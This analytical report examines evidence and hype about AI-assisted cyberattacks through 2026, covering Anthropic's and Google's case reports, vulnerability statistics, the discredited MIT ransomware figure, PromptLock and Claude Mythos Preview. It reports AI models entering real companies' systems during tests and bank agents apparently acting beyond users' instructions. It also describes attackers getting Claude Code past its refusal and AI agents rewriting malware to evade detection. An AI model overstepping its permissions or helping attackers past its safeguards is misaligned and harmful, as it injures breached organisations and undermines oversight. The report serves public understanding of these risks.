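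Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, but doesn't explain how it counted. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. By time, people did about 1 to 14 per cent of the work in these examples. But a ten-minute decision about which network to enter may matter more than an hour of scanning, and the examples leave out the work of building the software.

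At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which Anthropic treats as proof that the system was working autonomously. A person could not have typed each request at that pace, but ordinary scanning software is also fast, so speed alone doesn't show how much judgement the model exercised. Anthropic's account of Claude working out which passwords opened which systems is better evidence of judgement. Outsiders cannot easily check that account, because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other investigators could look for in their own records.

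Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group relied mainly on freely available penetration testing tools, and its own code mostly connected them to the model.

CSIS accepts that the case was significant but does not consider it typical. It was one of the first confirmed cases of its kind, and a state-backed group was probably responsible. CSIS considers the breach of the Mexican agencies more representative, because one person directed every stage. In that breach, Claude Code at first refused to scout the targets, but the operator got around this and was running a live attack within 40 minutes.

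Anthropic describes the group behind the campaign as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so the campaign shows what such a group could do with a 2025 model. It doesn't by itself support Anthropic's broader conclusion that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale.

### The first zero-day exploit traced to AI

Google's May 2026 report describes the first zero-day exploit that its analysts believe an attacker developed with AI. The exploit, a script, bypassed two-factor authentication (a second check after the password) in a popular open-source program for managing computers through a web browser. Criminals had planned to use it against many targets at once.

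The analysts did not think the criminals had used Gemini, so they had to judge from the code whether they had used another model. The code contained detailed help menus, textbook formatting, a made-up severity score for the flaw, and many explanatory notes like those in programming lessons. Models often write code this way, and criminals have little reason to document a tool so thoroughly.

Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The evidence is stronger for the writing, since a skilled person could have found the flaw and then had a model write much the same script. The analysts' evidence for the discovery is the type of flaw, which was an exception the developer had written into the program on the basis of a mistaken trust assumption. Automated scanners tend to miss such errors because they are designed to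 look for crashes and mishandled input. A model can detect that the exception contradicts the purpose of the login check, but so can a careful human reader.

There is no sign that the planned attack succeeded. Google worked with the program's maker on the flaw and believes its discovery may have kept the exploit from being used. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably hindered them. They would also have needed a valid username and password for each target. According to The Next Web, Google said the group had "a strong record" of mass exploitation, so AI did not turn beginners into experts here.

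John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, told reporters that for every zero-day traceable to AI there were "probably many more out there". That is plausible, because an attacker could have deleted the telltale notes in minutes, and investigators will mostly catch careless attackers. But this reasoning gives no basis for estimating how many hidden cases there are.

Totals from before 2026 show no surge. Google tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, down from a record of 100, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group cautions that its count may be incomplete.

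### The cases Anthropic reported in September 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the espionage campaign's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Most of the cyber operations in its new report used AI to carry out or coordinate the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what was stolen.

One operator, whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In one intrusion, the operator stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. AI agents tested the operator's malware against security products and rewrote any detected malware until the products no longer detected it. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers by learning to recognise their tools, but Anthropic argues that a capable attacker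 could now escape detection faster than defenders can restore it, "at least in theory".

Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

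These cases weaken CSIS's view that autonomous attacks are largely aspirational. They also show criminal activity that Hughes and colleagues could hardly have seen on forums, where they found almost no discussion of agents up to the end of 2025. However, Anthropic states that it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so readers can't tell what share of the malicious activity on Claude they make up.

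Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It tries to judge how much AI helped by looking at the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but it has no comparison with the same people working without AI. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, so the more convincing example is a lone political activist who used stolen access keys and sustained a campaign against several victims. However, the activist's earlier skill is hard to judge from a provider's records.

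None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Anthropic says safeguards on these models greatly reduce their usefulness for harmful cyber work. The absence of known cases is consistent with that claim, but also with undetected misuse.

Anthropic, Google and CSIS largely agree about what most attackers gain from language models. Google's analysts found that attackers most often use models for research and solving technical problems, as other people do. Anthropic sees a greater danger in models speeding up every stage of an attack than in the mass production of exploits.

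### Twice as many known flaws

Case reports can't show how common AI-assisted attacks are, so analysts also look at the total number of disclosed vulnerabilities. Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities normally receive an identifier in a shared international list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and their exploitation, counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

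VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4 per cent. That sounds reassuring, but the number of exploited flaws is the total multiplied by the share:

2025: 48,150 × 0.014 ≈ 670

2026, to mid-November: 100,222 × 0.014 ≈ 1,400

If the share of flaws that attackers exploit is constant, they are exploiting about twice as many as a year earlier. VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026.

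Direct counts also rose, though by different amounts. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 422 of the flaws published in 2025, about 1 per cent, CyberScoop reported. The 2026 figure is more than three times as high, but it may include older flaws that attackers first exploited in 2026. Greig (2026), in *Google*, a report for the news site The Record, writes that Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two-thirds. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts the increase in Google's count at almost 100 per cent, possibly by comparing the same months of each year.

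The two companies' totals for 2026 differ roughly tenfold, partly because what counts as "exploited" depends on where one looks. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy servers that VulnCheck set up in November with flawed versions of a medical records program. Attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours after those flaws received CVE numbers. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, all from 12 internet addresses. VulnCheck added all eight flaws to its catalogue, while the US government's catalogue listed none. Official lists can therefore miss real attacks, but VulnCheck's catalogue counts a flaw that a few people tried on a decoy the same as one that let criminals into a thousand companies.

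The share of published flaws that are exploited is less reliable than it looks. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such figures, deliberately does not calculate it. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published flaws without giving attackers anything new. The share for 2026 may also still rise, because recent flaws have had little time to attract attacks. About 40 per cent of the flaws published in 2026 by mid-November had appeared since the end of August. Half of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in the first half of the year had been public for more than 80 days before it had evidence of an attack.

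That median delay was 120 days in 2025. Attackers may be getting faster, but a surge in new flaws would shorten the median anyway, because more of the flaws available to exploit would be recent. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports two pieces of evidence against a general acceleration. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200 in the half-year, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29 per cent in 2025 to 23 per cent.

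### How much of the increase is due to AI

*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of 2026's new flaws with AI's help. This is an expert judgement, because few finders state how they worked. For the first half of the year, VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, about 3 per cent of the roughly 37,000 published. By November, it credited Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview with about 0.5 per cent of the year's total.

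Attackers had exploited 14 of those 1,061 flaws, or 1.3 per cent, which is close to the overall rate. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 0.8 and 2.2 per cent. Patrick Garrity, who did the analysis, concluded that the most advanced models were for now more likely to help defenders than attackers. The data can't fully support that comparison because it covers flaws that researchers reported and credited to AI, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has good reason not to report it.

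The new flaws are also less serious on average. The security company Trend Micro (2026) reports that the share rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown. If the total doubles while the critical share halves, the number of critical flaws stays the same. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, similarly objects to counting the fixes in a software update, because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others.

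Counts of published exploits have the same problem. VulnCheck's researchers review code that people post online as proof that an exploit works. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written examples had become common for high-profile flaws. The researchers' most common reason for rejecting a submission on the code-sharing site GitHub was that it contained no exploit.

The number of new flaws in 2026 exceeded experts' main forecasts. In February, the incident response association FIRST expected about 60,000, with a 10 per cent chance of more than 118,000, Computer Weekly reported. FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000 at mid-year, and Greig reports that by late September experts were projecting 96,000. The actual total had passed that figure by 13 November. At the pace of September to mid-November, the year would end with about 120,000, just within the range that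 FIRST had given a 10 per cent chance in February.

### How attackers get in

Vulnerability counts cover only some attacks, because many intruders log in instead of exploiting a flaw. CSIS reports that 82 per cent of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that weaknesses in identity, such as stolen passwords or excessive access rights, played a material role in almost 90 per cent of its investigations. These weaknesses were not necessarily the way in each time, and the company's clients are not a random sample of victims. Still, doubling the number of exploited flaws would not double the number of break-ins if most intruders already have a password.

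When attackers do use flaws, they often choose ones that somebody else has found. Google attributes the rise in exploitation during 2026 to attackers quickly turning serious, published flaws into working attacks, rather than to a surge in zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Its analysts think attackers may find it easier to have a model work out a flaw from its fix than to search for a new one. In the experiment by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 worked out flaws from Firefox fixes.

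An autonomous agent built by the security firm Hacktron AI found a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. The flaw became public in February, and Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days and five more within seven. Although AI found the flaw for defenders, attackers benefited wherever customers had not yet installed the fix. Google's account doesn't establish whether the attackers used AI too.

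### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A larger alarm followed in the autumn. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had disclosed the flaws to them after audits with OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites installed the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

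By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. Nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

Attackers' access to AI did not produce a wave of known break-ins in those five days, even with two critical flaws in software that most websites run. This doesn't establish whether the fear was exaggerated or the precautions averted a disaster. Owners who restricted their sites or installed the fix quickly removed many targets, and nobody knows how many sites attackers would otherwise have reached. Victims can also take weeks to notice a break-in.

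### Break-ins during tests

Some break-ins in 2026 were accidents that happened while models were being tested. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and Google said in September that Gemini had breached three companies in a security test. These totals include only the accidents that the developers noticed and made public.

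Most surveys had not covered this risk, and the usual threat models also omit it. The formula for expected harm starts with the number of attackers, so an analyst who counted only people with bad intentions would have estimated zero expected harm from these tests.

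## How vendors, laboratories and the press described the threat

Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so nobody has a reliable figure for how many attacks involve it. In April 2025 the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025) stated that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management's cybersecurity research programme, and the other two worked at Safe Security, which sells an AI-based system for estimating cyber risk. Security researchers ridiculed the paper that October and MIT Sloan took it offline, but the figure had already spread.

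### How the paper counted AI attacks

Siegel and colleagues labelled certain ransomware groups "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups. Eight groups, from LockBit with 815 attacks to FunkSec with 74, account for all 2,272 supposedly AI-driven attacks, or 80.83 per cent of the total of 2,811. Under this rule, if one member of LockBit had once used a chatbot to translate an email, all 815 of its attacks would count.

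Gooding (2025) points out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that the team neither defined "AI-enabled" nor published its data. Some public evidence links two of the eight groups, FunkSec and Black Basta, to AI tools. Those two carried out 263 of the attacks, or 9 per cent of the total, and nobody has shown that each attack involved AI.

The total is misleading too. Siegel and colleagues call the 2,811 attacks the "total recorded ransomware events", but that number is exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks they list for ten groups. Eight of those groups account for the 80.83 per cent, and the other two, Play and Medusa, account for the remaining 539 attacks. The percentage is therefore the eight groups' share of attacks by all ten, not their share of all ransomware attacks. The researchers also label all ten groups "AI associated" in the list's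 title, so if they had applied that label consistently, the result would have been 100 per cent.

The examples that Siegel and colleagues gave were also poor. They presented the 2017 WannaCry attack as AI-powered, wrote that the ransomware group REvil used AI to tailor its demands, and credited two older malware families with "AI-like features". Criminals had long used ordinary programming to pick out valuable files, disguise code and delete backups.

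The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said none of its sources supported the claim about REvil. Gooding reports that the US government advisories the paper cites don't mention AI at all. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, had tracked many of the named groups professionally and said they did not use AI. He also objected that several groups in the paper had died out before 2023. His objection discredits those examples but doesn't affect the percentage, because all eight groups counted were attacking companies in 2024.

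### How the figure spread

In the paper's statistics, Siegel and colleagues attribute the attacks to "AI-enabled Threat Actors", which describes the attackers, not the attacks. In its summary, they make the stronger claim that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". An MIT Sloan blog post was then titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.

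In a September trade publication article, *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Sivesind also wrote that criminals were deploying agents able to run ransomware campaigns by themselves, which was close to the paper's claim that AI was automating entire attacks. A journalist who trusted the paper's summary could therefore mislead readers without exaggerating it.

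MIT's name made the figure look like independent research. Gooding notes that companies pay to take part in the MIT programme, and that the paper ended by urging businesses to adopt AI for managing cyber risk, which is what Safe Security sells. The technology news site Techzine reports that critics also objected to two MIT professors sitting on Safe Security's board. The paper's method proves the figure wrong, but these commercial ties do not. Gooding's own employer, Socket, also sells security products.

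MIT Sloan removed the paper by 31 October and said that it was being updated. Its own article on the subject, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, now carries a note that the editors have removed references to the paper. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Michael Siegel defended the work's main points, which he described as the growing use of AI in ransomware, the need to "find a way to measure it", and the steps companies could take to prepare. Those points are much easier to defend than the paper's figure for AI's role, which was given to two decimal places. Researchers can't know the figure that precisely if they still need a way to measure it.

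Gooding reports that an October 2025 article in the magazine CSO Online cited a CrowdStrike-sponsored survey of 1,100 security leaders, in which 38 per cent of chief information security officers ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. Beaumont said he had never seen such an incident. Executives who read that AI drives most ransomware may tell pollsters that it is a top concern, which then produces another alarming headline. Nobody has shown that the MIT paper influenced these answers, but either way the survey adds no evidence about attacks.

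### PromptLock, the "first AI-powered ransomware"

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files and shares them with security companies.

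PromptLock carried instructions in plain English in place of the malicious code that ordinary ransomware carries. It sent the instructions to an open-weight OpenAI model and ran the scripts that the model wrote in reply. The scripts could differ each time, which would make them harder for antivirus software to recognise. Because the model ran on the user's own computer, OpenAI would have no record of the requests.

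ESET's announcement was right that the program was real, worked as ransomware and depended on a language model. ESET also said that the program seemed to be a proof of concept or unfinished, and that it had not appeared in any actual attack. Yet Slashdot later described ESET as believing that it had found the ransomware "in the wild", meaning in criminal use. Many people who saw only the words "first AI-powered ransomware" probably also concluded that criminals were using it.

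The correction could also mislead, because calling PromptLock "just" a university project suggests that it was harmless. Criminals with similar skills could have built the same thing. PromptLock is good evidence of capability, but it is no evidence that criminals had begun using such tools, and it doesn't show that ransomware written this way would earn more money.

### Spoiled food and bank accounts

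On 11 October 2026, hackers attacked refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. *Cyberattack destroys food at hundreds of French grocery stores* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the attack affected at least 400 shops and heated some refrigerators to more than 50°C. Eleven days later, in *Breaking news* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus listed the attack among signs that AI was causing a cybersecurity crisis and wrote that it "may have been facilitated by agents".

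The following day, *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) examined Marcus's article. Lawson had previously studied warnings of disaster in American debates about cybersecurity, and found the same tactics in the article. Conflation means combining quite different threats into one that seems larger than any of them. Strategic ambiguity means writing so vaguely that readers supply their own conclusion, for example by describing real damage and only hinting at its cause. Appropriation means using the fear caused by one event to raise concern about a different threat.

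Marcus's article groups together AI agents in American bank accounts, the French attack, a wave of cyberattacks in Japan, break-ins by OpenAI's models, a Latin American hacking group, deepfakes and harm to education. Its headline was that American banks "are taking hits from AI agents", and the evidence came from Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

Mills reports that customers had generally given these agents permission and their own passwords. Banks objected because most banks require people to log in themselves. The word "hits" gives the wrong impression, because this is closer to lending an assistant your bank card than to a robbery. CBS News used a milder headline for the same story, *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026).

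The agents created a security problem. According to Mills, some seemed to act beyond their users' instructions, and one bank executive said it was hard to tell an authorised agent from one that had gained access by itself. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, though its spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms.

Marcus also argued that regulators should not concentrate on the most advanced models, because existing ones already cause harm in many areas. A varied list supports that argument much better than it supports the claim that the cybersecurity "perfect storm" Marcus predicted in January 2025 had arrived.

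The charge of strategic ambiguity is strongest against the sentence about refrigerators. Its "may have" is hard to refute because it remains true until investigators rule agents out. Lawson found that the Wikipedia page Marcus linked to didn't mention AI agents. Experts consulted by Politico thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods against devices needlessly exposed to the internet. In late November, the Japanese technology site クラウド Watch put the number of affected locations at 700 and pointed to publicly accessible control panels and weak passwords (*冷蔵庫が50度に 仏スーパー700拠点を襲ったサイバー攻撃とAIの影*, 2026).

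Lawson overreaches in places. He cites "alarmed" and "racing" as examples of Marcus's vague and frightening language, but Marcus was quoting Axios, the news site that published Mills's report. He also calls an Associated Press story a textbook case of appropriation. The agency wrote that it was unclear whether the French attack involved AI, then quoted a professor who expected AI to increase such attacks and raised the possibility of an experiment by an AI laboratory. This was speculative but not absurd, since AI developers had admitted earlier that year that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Readers may still have associated the spoiled food with AI, as Lawson argues.

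An analysis of rhetoric can show that an article gives readers poor reasons for a belief, but not that the belief is false or that the writer set out to frighten people. Lawson also criticises Marcus for confident statements about the future, and that criticism is easy to support. For example, Marcus's prediction that "Things will get worse" has no date or measure, so nobody could check whether it came true.

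### Why such stories spread

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In one experiment, most participants judged that letters such as K appear more often at the start of English words than in third place. These letters are more common in third place, but words that begin with them come to mind more easily. Similarly, an attack that leaves hundreds of supermarkets full of spoiled food is easier to remember than a criminal logging in with a stolen password. If a news story connects such an attack with AI, readers may overestimate how common AI-assisted attacks are.

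In 1979, the psychologists Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted reports of different causes of death in two American newspapers. The papers gave far more coverage to murders and accidents than to diseases that killed many more people, and readers' estimates of the death tolls had similar biases. This correlation didn't prove that the newspapers had caused the errors. Repeating the study for AI and hacking would be harder because it would require a reliable count of AI-assisted attacks to compare with the number of news stories.

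Availability explains how one person judges a risk. In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a broader theory, the social amplification of risk. In their account, information about a danger passes through scientists, officials, journalists and campaigners, each of whom can make the danger seem larger or smaller. The public then reacts, and the effects of that reaction, such as new laws or lost business, can be much larger than the original damage.

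The MIT figure fits this description well. The researchers turned a label for groups into a claim about attacks, the business school put the claim in a headline, and the trade press repeated it as established fact. However, the theory explains such sequences better than it predicts them, because it doesn't specify in advance which of the many weak papers published each year will become famous.

Repetition can also make one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that most ransomware attacks use AI, and believes that a news report of this is twice as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. One report should raise the estimate to 18 per cent, and five independent reports to 78 per cent. If all five repeat the same working paper, the estimate should stay at about 18 per cent, but a busy reader is unlikely to check the reports'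 sources.

People can spread reassurance in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why 'AI-Powered' Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* used the MIT controversy to advise security teams to focus "only on proven threats". The advice was reasonable as a warning against buying products to stop attacks that nobody had seen. But repairing a large company's systems can take months, and attackers' tools can change in that time. By April 2026, agents could solve hacking challenges that had defeated nearly every novice with a 2025 chatbot, so a company that waited for proof would have started preparing late.

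In October 2025, Beaumont and others said that they had never seen AI ransomware in their years of experience with real break-ins. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's explanation that attackers were still getting in through stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. Their experience was strong evidence against the 80 per cent figure, but by late 2026 it was no longer good evidence that criminals don't use agents, because Anthropic had reported several cases.

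### GPT-2 and the problem of successful warnings

AI laboratories were issuing warnings long before these disputes. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI at first withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a version with 124 million weights immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Some researchers had already accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

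The lack of misuse could mean that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger or that the delay had worked. In August 2019, two graduate students built and published a comparable model of the same size, more than two months before OpenAI released its own. Anyone could have misused the students' model during that time, but no wave of abuse became known. This suggests that withholding GPT-2 prevented little harm, though few people may have known about the students' model, and machine-written text is hard to detect.

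OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 came too early for that model but correctly anticipated how criminals would use its successors. Six years later, people who had worked in scam operations told researchers that they used ChatGPT daily to write and translate messages. People who remember only that nothing happened in 2019 can be too reassured by the case. It provides very little evidence about whether a later model can break into computers, because GPT-2 could barely write working code.

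Whether or not the danger was real, staged release also gave researchers time to study how convincing the text was and whether software could detect it, and gave developers some practice in deciding what to publish. But it prevented other researchers from examining the full model and made some of them more suspicious of later warnings.

A successful warning can look like a false alarm. Suppose criminals would use a new flaw to break into 1,000 companies if nobody acted, but a public warning persuades 90 per cent of those companies to install a fix in time. Criminals then break into only 100. An observer who compares the forecast of 1,000 with the result of 100 will conclude that the experts exaggerated tenfold, although the warning was accurate and prevented 900 break-ins.

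But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the disaster, so this defence needs evidence too. The best evidence usually comes from those who ignored the warning. The danger was real if criminals broke into most of the companies that failed to install the fix, and probably wasn't if those companies had no more trouble than the others.

Before 2000, governments and businesses spent heavily on repairing software that might fail when the date changed. Few serious failures followed, even in countries that had spent relatively little, such as Italy and South Korea. This suggests some of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries also benefited from software that companies elsewhere had repaired. After the PHP alarm of October 2026, researchers could compare websites that installed the fix quickly with those that didn't, if they allowed for differences in how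 attractive the sites were to attackers.

### Who gains from a frightening claim

A company that sells protection gains fairly directly when customers believe a threat is growing. The effect on an AI laboratory is less clear because it sells the technology it describes as dangerous. A model that can supposedly break into banks sounds powerful, which may impress investors and business customers. Warnings can also build support for rules that large companies can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't, and they can draw attention to the laboratories' own security products.

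Fear can also cost AI companies money, however. Mills reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi, like Morgan Stanley, were restricting outside agents. Such restrictions make agents less useful to potential customers. A laboratory that holds back a model also loses sales while its competitors continue to release theirs. A laboratory with purely commercial motives could just as easily keep quiet about danger, and it would face fair criticism if people were later harmed.

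Laboratories also have good reasons to issue warnings. They can test a model before outsiders have access, and they can see some kinds of misuse in their records that nobody else can. Defenders need time to repair systems, so a warning may come too late if laboratories wait until criminals have demonstrated a new ability. An announcement can serve both the public and the company, and outsiders usually can't tell which purpose mattered more.

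The evidence for a claim is a better guide to its reliability than the motives of whoever made it. Siegel and colleagues published no evidence for individual attacks, so nobody could check which ones they had correctly classed as AI-driven. Other security companies could examine PromptLock's code, which made it possible to establish what the program did and who had written it. A laboratory's claims about a model's abilities are easiest to trust when independent testers have access to the same model, as AISI did with Claude Mythos Preview. Its claims about how criminals use the model are harder to check, because the evidence is often private conversations that only the laboratory can read.

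## Claude Mythos Preview: the warnings of April 2026 and what followed

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it made several claims that outsiders could later check and one, about future harm, that is much harder to judge.

Anthropic said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

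The announcement gave three examples of flaws that developers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the computer.

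These were impressive discoveries, but they don't show that the model could break into any computer. The OpenBSD attack crashes a machine without letting the attacker in, and the Linux attack works only for someone who already has access.

Anthropic also predicted that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread, perhaps to developers who wouldn't handle them safely. It said attacks of all kinds could then become much more frequent and destructive. It gave no date or number for either prediction. It expected the same abilities to help defenders, who could use them to find and fix flaws first.

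### Restricted access

Anthropic therefore did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

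Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that what "concerned us most" was the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and link them into complete attacks. Many people instead read the announcement as a warning about finding flaws. The distinction matters because the evidence is much clearer on building exploits than on finding flaws.

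Some independent observers supported the restriction immediately, including the software developer Simon Willison, who published a post the same day titled *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

### The reaction and the sceptics

Governments and banks took the warning seriously. Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported on 20 May that technical staff at large and small banks were fixing scores of weaknesses. By early May, the White House was considering rules on how developers release new models after safety testing. The US government was divided over Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, while other parts were pressing for access to its model.

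Security practitioners told Reuters that much of this response was overblown. Isaac Evans of Semgrep, who accepted that the model was a real advance, blamed "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". A vulnerability researcher with early access said that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The difficulty was checking the bugs, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. But the researcher thought Mythos Preview lowered the barrier to entry, because it found more flaws with simpler instructions.

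Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official who now works at Halcyon, pointed out that attackers had become very good without AI. Some ransomware attacks already took less than an hour.

Practitioners also doubted that outsiders could easily get the most out of such a model. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's security chief, said the model needed ample computing power and a well-designed harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and limits. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street agreed that this was a barrier but expected it to fall "pretty quickly".

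The sceptics had good reasons to doubt that Mythos Preview would transform ordinary crime within weeks. But the lack of a crisis by 20 May was very weak evidence for their view, because only organisations that Anthropic had chosen were supposed to have the model. It was also little guide to what would happen once criminals had a similar model.

The communication gap arose partly because the two groups had different responsibilities. Practitioners want to know whether the attacks they face will soon change. Officials who oversee banks also have to consider an unlikely failure that could affect all the banks at once. The two groups could therefore agree on the model's ability and still disagree about how much to prepare.

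### A defence and a retraction

Days after Mythos was announced, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, called it "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth" in a video explainer. After critics accused him of alarmism, he estimated in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that there was about a 50 per cent chance people had overstated its abilities.

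Wiblin withdrew the claim that Mythos Preview could break into almost any computer. Apple's iPhone software is heavily protected, and only the most capable state-level attackers had shown they could break into it remotely. Anthropic also hadn't published enough to show that Mythos Preview could break into every up-to-date Windows, Mac or Linux machine. It might find serious flaws in all of them without being able to combine enough flaws to get in.

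But Wiblin thought a major response was justified, because society should prepare for what models can do and how fast they are improving, even if Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead of its rivals. If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good, he saw more reason for concern, since dangerous abilities were spreading faster than Anthropic had suggested. This is a strong reply to critics who argued that Mythos Preview was nothing special, but it doesn't answer Evans, who doubted how far the model's abilities would carry over to real attacks.

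Wiblin also argued that Anthropic could be proved wrong because it had published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of flaws it was keeping secret. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and in practice nobody can recover the text from it or write a different text with the same code. When Anthropic publishes a description, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the description hasn't changed.

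The hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, or prove when Anthropic found it. Anthropic (2026) says on its public disclosure dashboard that the date beside an entry comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it calculated or first listed the hash. Still, withdrawn entries stay on the list, so Anthropic can't quietly delete its mistakes.

### More flaws, or more searching?

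Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed. The count was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Recent figures were likely to rise because some flaws enter public records well after their discovery.

The increase coincided with Mythos Preview's arrival, but also with a large rise in spending on finding flaws. Glasswing alone offered up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme called Daybreak. Epoch AI says in a separate note on the count that easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase, though there may be other causes.

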